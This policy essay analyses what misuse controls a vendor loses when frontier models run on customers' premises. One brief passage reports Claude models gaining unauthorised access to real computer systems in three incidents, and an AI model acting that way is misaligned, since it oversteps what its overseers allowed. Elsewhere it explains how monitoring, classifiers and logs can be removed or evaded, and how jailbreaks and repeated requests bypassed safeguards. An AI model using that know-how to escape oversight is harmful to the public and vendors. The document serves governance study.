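The open layers may also help people attack other models. Huang and colleagues point out that someone with a working copy can study it for weaknesses and exploit them in related models. A SOLID customer can study 78 of Llama2-70B's 80 layers and run the complete model as often as it likes, so it could probably do much of this without stealing anything. SOLID adds no defence against *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. In a test on Llama2-7B, automatically generated jailbreaks succeeded 26.5% of the time with SOLID, while a dedicated defence reduced that to zero.

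SOLID leaves the vendor one place to intervene, because every request passes through the enclave. The vendor's software could check the request there before running the hidden layers, but it would not have access to the answer, which comes from layers that the customer controls and may have retrained.

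## What control over use the vendor loses and what can be restored

A filter in the enclave that can read requests but not answers gives a vendor only part of the control it has over a hosted model. On a hosted service, the vendor checks who the customer is, screens requests and answers, and compares activity over time and across accounts. Its staff investigate suspicious activity and can suspend the account. The vendor also fixes gaps in its safeguards and, if necessary, withdraws the model from everyone.

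Moving the model to the customer's building affects investigations much more than screening, because screening needs only software running beside the model, while an investigation needs people who are allowed to read the records.

| Step | Vendor-operated on-site system, such as an AWS AI Factory | Customer-operated system |
|---|---|---|
| Check the customer | Survives, since AWS negotiates with every buyer and inspects the site | Survives, but mostly before the sale |
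| Screen requests and answers | Probably survives, if AWS installs the vendor's filters | Weakens, because the customer can usually remove the filters |
| Compare activity over time and across accounts | Weakens, because software could compare accounts at one site but not across customers | Ends for the vendor, though the customer can still do it |
| Investigate | Weakens, because only the customer can read the conversations | Ends for the vendor |
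| Suspend a user or account | Weakens, because AWS would act only if somebody alerted it | Ends for the vendor |
| Correct the safeguards | Survives, through AWS | Weakens, because the correction waits until the customer installs it |
| Withdraw the model | Survives, through AWS, while the site's link works | Ends in practice, unless the model's keys expire |

Some entries for AI Factories are inferences, because AWS and Anthropic have not published a full list of the safeguards that run there.

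Vetting the customer is the easiest control to keep. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, people who do security work can apply for fuller access to Claude's cyber abilities by giving details of their organisation, describing their work and declaring their security controls. A vendor can ask the same of an on-site customer. But this mostly vets the organisation, and a bank may give tens of thousands of employees access to the model.

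Screening relies on *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. They can work in a building where no AWS employee may read the prompts, because the screening is automated. On a machine that the customer administers, the customer can switch off a classifier unless the vendor has locked it in an enclave with the model.

### Why Anthropic began to keep prompts for 30 days

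Many regulated companies used to buy Claude with zero data retention, so automated systems could check only one request at a time. Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It now keeps prompts and answers from covered models for at least 30 days by default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these as models whose abilities create elevated risk if misused, and lists the Fable and Mythos models. The Mythos models are the same underlying models as Fable with fewer safeguards, and only approved partners can use them.

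Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that a classifier may be able to detect espionage and extortion campaigns only by looking across many requests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's September threat report, in which an AI agent attacked roughly 50 organisations by delegating tasks to other agents and keeping stolen credentials between sessions.

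Stored records can help a system detect attackers. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and that each of the attacker's requests is 1.2 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an ordinary engineer. After one request, the chance that this user is an attacker is still about 0.01%. If the system can consider 50 such requests together, and they are independent evidence, the odds grow by a factor of 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. The chance is then about 48%, which is high enough to justify an investigation. The gain would be smaller in practice because real requests are not independent, but the system must store requests to get any of it.

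This argument is a reason to keep records for some time, but not a reason to choose 30 days in particular. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic has not claimed that detection requires exactly 30 days.

Anthropic also restricted its own staff's access to the stored conversations. By default no employee can read them, and a small group of approved reviewers gets access only in cases such as an automated flag. A tamper-proof log records each access. Many customers still could not accept the arrangement. Some must follow rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and a bank that lets another company hold its data may have to notify its own customers and change its contracts.

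### Following a stolen credential

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it developed with more than 100 customers. These customers included eight members of a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest American banks. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*.

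Under EFS, the customer can store the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems search the records for signs of serious misuse and send any warning to the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* quotes Wells Fargo's security chief on this arrangement: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

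Suppose someone steals the login of a software developer at a bank and uses it to get Claude's help attacking other companies. The login is valid, so the access system accepts it. Classifiers block the plainly dangerous requests, but others look like a developer's ordinary work.

The service saves the prompts and answers in the bank's cloud storage. Monitoring software scans a rolling window of this traffic and finds a pattern that suggests a stolen credential. It then creates an alert, which Anthropic calls a Safety Case, that contains no prompts or answers. According to Pogorelec, the bank's security team can collect the alert from its storage or receive it in its existing intrusion-monitoring system. An analyst can then open the conversations in the bank's own records, call the developer, learn that she has been on holiday all week, and cancel the login.

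If Anthropic held the records instead, one of its reviewers might suspect the same thing but could not easily find out about the holiday. The bank is better able to investigate in this case, and it also wants to stop the thief, who is inside its systems and spending its money.

If the bank had zero data retention and no records of its own, only the classifiers that check single requests could stop the thief. Anthropic reported that criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks, which suggests how long such access can last.

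In an AI Factory, the thief would probably need to get into the bank's network as well, because the model is inside it. This is an advantage of on-site deployment. Once inside, the thief would face the same classifiers, if AWS has installed them. Detecting the pattern would depend on EFS, or something like it, running there. If the bank operated the system alone, it would have to build or buy the detection itself.

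### When the customer judges its own alerts

The bank in this example is a victim, but EFS offers much less when the customer's own managers are responsible for the misuse. If a company has its staff use Claude to break into a competitor's network, the alert goes to the company that ordered the break-in.

An honest customer may also dismiss a real alert because it gets so many false ones. Suppose a bank has 10,000 users, one of whom has had their login stolen, and the monitoring catches 90% of stolen logins but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The bank will get about 100 false alerts and, most likely, one real alert. Checking them all at 20 minutes each would take an analyst most of a working week. If the misuse harms only strangers, the bank has little financial reason to hire a second analyst.

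Anthropic keeps some control, because its usage policy still applies and real-time classifiers still check the traffic. The storage, encryption and fully automated review are separate options, so a customer could keep its own records and still let Anthropic's staff review flagged conversations. But if a customer chooses fully automated review, the announcement does not explain whether Anthropic learns how many alerts the customer received, or what happens if nobody at the customer opens them. Help Net Security adds that Anthropic has not disclosed the length of the monitoring window, so customers cannot easily judge what the system might miss.

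Anthropic accepts these gaps in order to have any monitoring at all. Otherwise, a bank that could not legally let outsiders read its records would have stayed with older models under zero data retention or gone to another vendor.

### Where the system is running

EFS entered public beta in November 2026. On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Pogorelec lists EFS as available on Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft's service to follow. On Bedrock, AWS runs the safeguards and the data never leaves AWS's environment.

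Pogorelec wrote a week before Claude became available in AI Factories, and nobody has publicly confirmed that EFS works in them. AWS may be able to install the same software, since AI Factories run Claude through Bedrock. The records are harder to handle because EFS on AWS stores them in Amazon S3. If that meant S3 in the parent region, every prompt would leave the building, even though the customer had paid to keep it there. To prevent that, AWS would need to keep the records and run the detection on site.

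Whether a customer must keep records also depends on the model. Anthropic's retention rules apply wherever it offers a Covered Model, so a customer that runs Fable on site would probably have to keep 30 days of records or use an approved alternative. The rules do not cover Opus, Sonnet or Haiku, so a bank that runs one of those on site could probably choose to keep no records of conversations.

Anthropic has made an exception even for Fable by letting eligible customers use it with zero data retention in their internal applications until EFS is ready for them. Anthropic can withdraw this permission, for instance in response to misuse, but it is still a notable concession because Anthropic had described stored records as necessary for detecting the most sophisticated attacks. Thieves also steal logins from banks and hospitals, which may be unlikely to carry out attacks themselves.

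### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

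Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Amazon had found the problem, and AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog, writes in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that an AWS team also worked with Anthropic to improve Fable's protections. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after it disappeared.

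The episode shows that a vendor can recall a hosted model worldwide at once and return it with different safeguards. It is weaker evidence that the recall prevented harm. Anthropic tested older and less capable models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the same demonstration. The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that people already knew determined experts could get past any model's safeguards. Anthropic had an interest in making the flaw look minor, but researchers at the US government's AI testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

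The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, which annoys programmers, who are among Claude's main users.

If Fable had been running in AI Factories that June, AWS could presumably have stopped it there and installed the new classifier later. A foreign customer could not have kept it, because nearly all of its employees would have been foreign nationals under the order. An American customer with good staff records could have shown who had access, so it might have had a better argument for an exception than an anonymous website user.

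A vendor whose customers operate the model themselves would have had to ask each one to stop. If there were 50 customers, and half of those still using the old classifier replaced it each week, about six would still have it three weeks after the correction came out. The danger at those sites might be smaller than on a public service, because fewer people could reach the model to exploit the flaw. But the vendor would not know which sites they were unless the customers told it.

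In the same post, Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. It can keep that promise only where it, or a partner like AWS, can change the software.

### A dispute over who sets the limits

So far, usage control has meant preventing what nearly everyone would call misuse, but Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department was about uses the department considered lawful.

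Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025. In later negotiations, Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. The talks failed, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts both the military's use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it in their work for the Pentagon.

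The department's central argument was that it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations, according to *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), a post on a conservative legal blog. This is a serious argument, because elected governments and courts normally decide what an army may do, and a commander does not want to learn during an operation that a company considers the operation a breach of its terms.

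Anthropic argued in court that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's powers. Its position on the uses themselves is also defensible, because the developer may know better than the buyer how often a model makes mistakes. A company does not become a threat to national security by declining to sell its product for a certain purpose. The department could have bought another model without imposing a designation that also affects what contractors may use.

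The courts have split, partly because the department relied on two separate legal designations. In August 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that one of them was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). The majority held that the department had sufficient grounds to see Claude's continued integration into its systems as a national-security risk. The court delayed when the ruling takes effect, and Anthropic said it was considering a further challenge.

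OpenAI handled the conflict differently in its agreement with the same department. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", the wording the department had wanted from Anthropic, but OpenAI set three red lines. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*, they rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems.

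To enforce the red lines, OpenAI relies heavily on where the model runs. *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers itself. OpenAI does not put models on *edge devices*, meaning hardware in the field such as a drone, where somebody might build them into a weapon. It expects this arrangement to let it verify independently that the department respects the red lines.

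"Verify" may be too strong a word, because a classifier can detect a request to match names against a list of addresses but may not be able to determine whether the list comes from a lawful investigation or a surveillance programme. Still, OpenAI would have far less information if the department ran the model alone.

An AI Factory is a data centre, so OpenAI could sell its models to a defence ministry for use there without breaking its rule about devices in the field. But if AWS's promise to customers holds for OpenAI as it does for Anthropic, OpenAI will not see the prompts, so it could not use the checks it describes for the cloud to verify that the ministry respects OpenAI's red lines.

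OpenAI has said it does not think Anthropic deserves the supply-chain label. But OpenAI kept full discretion over its own safeguards, so a future disagreement about a classifier could raise much the same question.

### What can replace the vendor's monitoring

A vendor that cannot monitor its model can still arrange for some controls to operate at the customer's site. The methods below are mostly untested for large proprietary models on customers' premises, so the case for them is based more on how they work than on experience.

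**Safeguards shipped with the model.** The vendor can put its classifiers in the same enclave as the weights and release the key only to a machine that proves it is running them. This restores screening, and the software could also keep its own short record of requests to compare them over time. This approach works best when the whole model is in the enclave, because the classifiers can then check answers as well as requests.

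The main weakness is that the safeguards go out of date. Anthropic considered the safeguards it shipped with Fable 5 the strongest it had ever applied, yet the government demanded action within three days. A vendor that cannot correct a classifier quickly has to make it stricter from the start, so a customer that chooses a more isolated product also gets a more cautious one. Anthropic already sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. At a site with 20,000 legitimate requests a day, blocking one more percent of them would interrupt someone's work 200 times a day.

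**Sealed logs.** The enclave can write a record of every conversation that the customer stores but cannot secretly alter. One common method gives each entry a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If someone changes or removes an entry, every later fingerprint stops matching. A customer could recalculate the whole chain to hide the change, so the site should regularly send its latest fingerprint to the vendor or a neutral third party. A fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the prompts and is typically 32 bytes long, however large the log, so someone could carry it out of an air-gapped site on paper.

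Anthropic already keeps a tamper-proof log of its reviewers' access to customers' data, which protects customers from the vendor. A sealed log at the customer's site would protect the vendor from the customer, but it would only preserve evidence. Someone would still have to read it, and the customer and vendor would have to agree beforehand on what could justify opening it, perhaps a court order or a serious cyberattack traced to the site. The log would probably be a stronger deterrent to an employee who expects an investigation than to a government that can refuse to allow one.

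**Expiring keys.** If the model needs a new key every 30 days and the vendor decides on a random day to stop issuing them, the model runs for another 15 days on average and 30 at most. That is far better than no limit, but it would be slow in an emergency. Shorter periods reduce the delay but make it more likely that a lost connection or a late courier shuts down a hospital's system.

An expiring key does not help the vendor detect problems, but it becomes more useful if the vendor sets conditions for renewal, such as running the latest classifiers and providing an up-to-date fingerprint of the log. The customer then has a regular reason to install corrections. In the earlier example of 50 customers, none could run an old classifier for more than a month after the vendor made the new one a condition. A defence ministry would probably refuse such terms, because the vendor would in effect decide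 every month whether the ministry could keep using its model. An expiring key also cannot stop a thief who has already copied the decrypted weights from using them.

An outside auditor with the right clearances could read the records that the vendor may not see. This is the most direct remedy when a customer judges its own alerts, because the auditor can check a random sample to see whether the customer handled each alert properly. If the customer wrongly dismissed a fraction *f* of its alerts, a sample of *n* has about a 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ chance of including at least one wrongly dismissed alert. If *f* is 5%, a sample of 60 is enough for a 95% chance.

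That calculation assumes that the auditor recognises a mistake and that the sample comes from a complete list. A sealed log would help ensure that the list is complete. The calculation also leaves out misuse that never set off an alert. An auditor who visits once a year may discover an attack many months after it ended, and if the customer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has some reason to be lenient. Banks are used to examiners who read confidential files, so they may accept audits more readily than most customers. The vendor would have to act on the auditor's findings without seeing the conversations behind them.

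## How much catastrophic harm depends on who runs the model

How much it matters that a vendor loses control over the use of its model depends on the worst that people could do with the model, and on whether they could have done it anyway. An auditor who uncovers a fraud many months late can still help the victims recover some of their money, but finding out months later that somebody used a model to help start an epidemic helps hardly anyone.

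### The argument for restricting access

Huang and colleagues support their claim that on-site deployment exposes vendors to misuse by citing Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey of ways AI could cause harm on an enormous scale. In discussing deliberate misuse, Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens, and assume that the chance of a man-made pandemic is proportional to that number. By this reasoning, an AI assistant that gave three million people this ability would make such a pandemic 100 times as likely.

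They would let people use dangerous models only through cloud services, which can limit what users do, and only after checking who the customers are. They also want developers to be legally liable for harm their models do. Because nobody can undo a leak, they want developers to guard the weights, eventually perhaps as well as the best government agencies guard their secrets.

The chapters by Hendrycks and colleagues on malicious use and organisational failure do not discuss closed models that customers run on their own machines. The nearest case is a fictional story in which a biotechnology company gives a powerful model to approved researchers, the model leaks within weeks, and an extremist group uses it to design a virus that kills millions. The beginning resembles the real leak of Meta's LLaMA, but because the story is fictional, it isn't evidence of how often a leak would lead to such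 a catastrophe.

Huang and colleagues have therefore extended the argument to a new case. This is reasonable when the customer operates the model itself, because the check on the customer is then the only one left, but it is less reasonable for an AI Factory.

The assumption of proportionality is also rough. Most people who could make a biological weapon don't want to, and those who want to may be stuck on a step that a chatbot can't do for them, such as keeping cells alive in a laboratory. Restricting access also creates a risk, which Hendrycks and colleagues take seriously. If only a few governments and companies control powerful AI, they could use it for surveillance and propaganda and become very hard to remove from power. A vendor that decides alone who may use its model protects people from terrorists but adds to this risk.

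### Customers, intruders and thieves

A model on a customer's site could contribute to a catastrophe if the customer's own leaders misuse it, someone misuses the customer's access, or a thief takes the weights.

Few customers' leaders are likely to plan a catastrophe, though a vendor with 100 sites has 100 management teams to worry about. A terrorist group would struggle to pass AWS's inspection or pay for the installation. A government is the more plausible danger, because it has the laboratories, hackers and police to act on the model's output. In an AI Factory, the classifiers and AWS's off switch would probably remain in place, but the people responsible for the misuse would also hold the records of it. A government that operated the model itself could remove the classifiers, fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests, and keep using it after the vendor objected.

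Many more people could misuse a customer's access without its leaders knowing. If 100 banks each gave the model to 20,000 employees, two million people could use it. If one person in a million would attempt mass murder given the means, about two of those employees would. But an employee who asked a bank's model for help would leave a record on the employer's network under their own name, so someone with such plans would run less risk of being caught by downloading an open-weight model at home.

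The records are less likely to deter an outside hacker who steals an employee's login, as happened in some of the misuse that Anthropic has reported. But the customer can cancel the login once it notices the theft.

A thief with the weights faces only the model's trained refusals, and can remove those. How many people can then use the model depends on whether the thief shares it. An intelligence agency would presumably keep its copy secret and give it to a small, skilled team. A thief who posts the files online, as Mistral's leaker did, gives the model to everyone who can buy or rent enough hardware. The vendor could ask cloud companies and download sites to refuse to host it, but that would inconvenience amateurs more than it would an organised group with its own servers.

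| | Safeguards that remain | People who could do it | Can anyone stop it once they notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's leaders | In an AI Factory, probably the classifiers and AWS's power to stop the service; on the customer's own machines, whatever it chooses to keep | A few at each customer | AWS can, if somebody tells it; if the customer operates the machines, hardly anyone can |
| An employee or intruder using the customer's access | The same, plus the customer's own security staff | Thousands at a large customer, and anyone who steals a login | The customer can, by cancelling the login |
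| A thief with the weights | Trained refusals, which fine-tuning can remove | A small team if the thief keeps the copy; anyone with the hardware if the thief publishes it | Nobody can recover every copy |

Ending someone's access only helps while they still need the model. An AI agent breaking into a company's network needs the model continuously, so switching it off may end the attack. But someone who already has working instructions for making a pathogen can do without the model, and if they succeed, the disease can spread faster than any response. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the omicron variant of the coronavirus had infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its discovery.

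The most important safeguard against biological weapons is therefore the one that blocks the request. Investigators and an off switch can still do a lot to limit the harm from a cyberattack after it has begun. An AI Factory probably keeps the classifiers that block requests but loses the vendor's investigators, so it loses more protection against hackers than against bioterrorists. A customer-operated model can lose both the classifiers and the investigators.

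Harm can also be unintended. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. If an agent did the same from inside an AI Factory, the evidence would be in the customer's records, which Anthropic could not search.

### How much the models help

*Uplift* is the extra ability someone gains from using AI. It is hard to measure for biological weapons because researchers cannot responsibly let volunteers try to make them.

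The most direct evidence is a randomised trial of 153 novices working in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This counts against the idea that a chatbot can make anyone capable of a biological attack. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and current ones are much more capable. The trial also didn't test how much a model would help a trained biologist, who already has the laboratory skills and may lack only a plan.

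More recently, in November 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for helping people make novel chemical or biological weapons. It already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached a lower threshold, for known weapons. The Opus judgement matters for AI Factories because AWS offers Opus on site, while Mythos is not on AWS's list for them. Although Anthropic is judging its own products, it had a commercial reason to place Opus below the lower threshold and did not do so.

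The evidence that models help attackers is much stronger for cyberattacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks with weaknesses for an attacker to find. One range involves a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, shows leading models completing a good part of such attacks by themselves. The ranges have no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be harder for a model to attack.

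Attacks on real software have also become cheap. Browser makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, and a skilled attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did this for six Firefox releases. For about $1,000 each, it produced attacks that need only one click from the victim.

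In October 2026, a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He also thinks the strain on emergency security teams may be a sign that the system is working, because people are finding and repairing the flaws. Defenders use the same models as attackers, so a rise in known flaws doesn't necessarily mean an equal rise in harm.

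Misuse in biology could do more harm than misuse in cybersecurity, but the evidence that current models make that harm more likely is weaker. AI clearly helps cyberattackers. Most attacks so far have caused financial loss and disruption rather than mass death, though an attack on hospitals or a power grid could kill many people.

### What the customer's copy adds to the risk

Some deployments of a dangerous model are more dangerous than others. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed a way to estimate marginal risk. They specify a threat and a type of attacker, then establish the existing risk and defences. Next they assess how much risk the new model adds, how easily people could defend against that added risk, and which assumptions the answer depends on. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and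 found six incomplete.

Kapoor and colleagues designed the method for open-weight models, but it also suits on-site deployment because the analyst can choose the baseline. For a bank that wants to run Claude on site, the two most important baselines are the same bank using Claude as a hosted service and an attacker using the best open-weight model.

Running the model on the bank's own infrastructure adds risk compared with a hosted service because safeguards are lost and the model could be stolen; the bank's employees are the same people either way. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed service is safe, since people get around its protections. They also note that defenders routinely look for software flaws, so a vendor watching every request may still not recognise an attacker.

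The harm depends on how many attempts at misuse succeed. Suppose that a hosted service stops 80 of every 100 serious attempts, and an AI Factory, with no vendor staff to investigate, stops 70. The number that succeed rises by half, from 20 to 30. If the bank operated the model itself and stopped only 10, the number would rise to 90, four and a half times as many as on the hosted service. These figures are invented, and nobody has published real ones. They illustrate that when safeguards are good to begin with, weakening them modestly can greatly increase the number of successful attacks. With an AI Factory, attackers would first have to get inside the bank's network, which would offset some of the increase.

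An attacker who can't get into the bank's systems can download a slightly older open-weight model instead. Estimates of how much older vary with who measures the gap and what they test.

| | Best open-weight model tested | How far it was behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
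| Cybersecurity, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the day a public closed model first matched the score of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. That was 64 days before Moonshot released the weights in November, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Developers may have reached the same score even earlier with models they kept private.

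Three months is probably too short an estimate of how far open models lag in dangerous abilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on an index of cyber ability from the research group Epoch AI. AISI found a gap of about four months on separate, narrow tasks but nearly seven on its simulated attacks, which require long planning. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten behind on private ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private-test figure may be more accurate.

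The gap may be closing, though. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released through most of 2025. On 8 December 2026, it reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June to approved partners only, and five months later anyone could download a model with comparable cyber abilities.

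Open-weight models also have weak safeguards against misuse. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got past this by repeating the request a few times. In a test by the safety organisation SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks that could serve either medicine or weapons, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. For most attackers, a six-month-old open-weight model that follows their instructions is more useful than a bank's newer model with classifiers and logging.

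A stolen copy of the bank's model would be both new and unguarded, giving the thief a head start over open-weight models. If an open-weight model catches up *G* days after a closed model's release, a theft on day *t* gives a head start of *G* − *t* days, and one after day *G* gives none. If the theft is equally likely on any day of the first year, the average head start is *G*² / 730 days, so doubling the gap makes it four times as long. The average is 12 days for a gap of 93 days, and 54 days for a gap of 198 days (six and a half months).

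This calculation assumes that the customer keeps the same model all year, which few customers would want. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, about one every 11 weeks. If a site always held the latest version of a model updated that often, its copy would be about 38 days old on average when stolen. The average head start would then be 55 days with the shorter gap and 160 with the longer one. Frequent updates make a site more useful to the customer but also a much more valuable target for thieves.

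How much damage a thief could do in 160 days depends on the threat. Five months is enough for a criminal group with a list of targets, but a biological attack might take longer to prepare, and by then the thief could have an open-weight model of the same quality. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to find and repair flaws with the best closed models before attackers have anything as good, and a theft takes away some of that time. The thief's head start would matter far more if the developers of open-weight models stopped publishing their best work, because no open-weight model might then match the stolen copy for years.

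The baseline also depends partly on vendors' security. Anthropic accused Moonshot and other companies of distilling Claude on a large scale, and Moonshot's model is now the best that anyone can download. If distillation helps open-weight models catch up, a vendor that lets more of its models' abilities leak narrows the gap between its models and open-weight ones, and can then cite the narrower gap as a reason the next leak would do little harm.

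### What developers' safety frameworks require of outside copies

The leading developers have written frameworks that tie safeguards to a model's most dangerous abilities. Running a model on a customer's site raises the question of whether those rules still apply outside the developer's own systems.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deployed a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity. In an AI Factory, OpenAI would have to rely on AWS to run many of those safeguards, or offer only models below that level.

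In 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security roughly in line with RAND's SL2 for models that reached its first thresholds in biology and cybersecurity, and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up AI research. A careful bank running a model on its own site could meet SL2 but not a strict reading of SL3. Google's air-gapped product, which customers can operate themselves, is therefore easier to reconcile with SL2.

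Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dealt with the question most directly. The versions that applied in late 2024 and 2025 required Anthropic to document how a model would meet its security and misuse standards even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. An outsider worried about AI Factories would want this, since the standard stayed the same when somebody else held the copy. But Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026 and gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally, so the old clause doesn't prove what Anthropic must do now. Amazon's statement that AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements suggests that Anthropic still applies a similar rule to its partners. The statement doesn't show whether the policy obliged Anthropic to set those requirements or whether Anthropic could relax them for the next customer.

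## Who pays under contracts, law and insurance

In a hypothetical case, a bank pays a vendor $40 million a year to run a closed model on the bank's servers. A bank employee copies the weights and posts them online. The vendor loses $4 billion of expected profit because competitors can offer the same model for little more than the cost of running it. Eight months later, criminals remove the copy's trained refusals and use it to attack a group of hospitals, injuring patients and doing $1 billion of damage.

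These figures are illustrative. The bank's contract determines most of what it owes the vendor. The hospitals and patients signed no contract, so they have to rely on the law.

### What the vendor can recover from the bank

Standard contracts for AI models usually cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Here the cap is $40 million, so the vendor recovers at most 1% of its own loss.

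The vendor may recover much less, because many contracts also exclude lost profits, which make up nearly all of the loss. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* do both. Their only exception is for *indemnities*, which are promises to cover claims by third parties, so the limits still apply to a breach of confidentiality. Under these terms, the vendor could claim the cost of investigating the leak but not the $4 billion. The limits would also apply if it sued for negligence.

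Anthropic wrote these terms for a hosted service, in which it holds the customer's data and the customer never holds the weights. The mutual liability cap limits what Anthropic owes if it leaks that data. Once the weights are on the customer's machines, the same cap limits what the vendor can recover if the customer leaks them.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement lets either side claim lost profits for a breach of confidentiality, but the 12-month cap still applies unless a party was grossly negligent or committed wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* quotes the same exceptions from a 2026 version. The employee in this case acted wilfully, and the agreement makes each party responsible for its employees' breaches of confidentiality. With $3.96 billion at stake, the vendor would argue that the misconduct was therefore the bank's. The bank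 would reply that being responsible for an employee's breach is different from committing misconduct itself.

Mistral has more experience with customers who hold its weights, and it is stricter with some of them. Its *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), which apply when a customer gets the models through a cloud company or reseller, cap only Mistral's liability. They also rule out any limit on what either party owes for breaching the licence, the use restrictions or confidentiality, so a customer that leaked the weights could owe the full $4 billion.

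Customers who buy directly from Mistral seem to get better terms. In August 2026, Mistral changed its direct terms so that the liability cap also covers confidentiality breaches, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes in companies' contracts. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms*, a summary written by an AI model, puts the cap at 12 months' payments for either side. Mistral may have wanted to limit its own liability, since an exception for confidentiality breaches also applies when the vendor leaks the customer's data. If the summaries are right, Mistral gave up most of its claim against a direct customer that leaks a model.

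| Standard contract | Limit on what the customer owes for a leak | Can the vendor claim lost profits? | Most the vendor could claim in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 months' fees | No | Its direct costs, up to $40 million |
| OpenAI | 12 months' payments, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Yes, for a breach of confidentiality | $40 million, or the whole loss if the exception applies |
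| Mistral, through a partner | None | Yes | $4 billion, if the customer can pay it |
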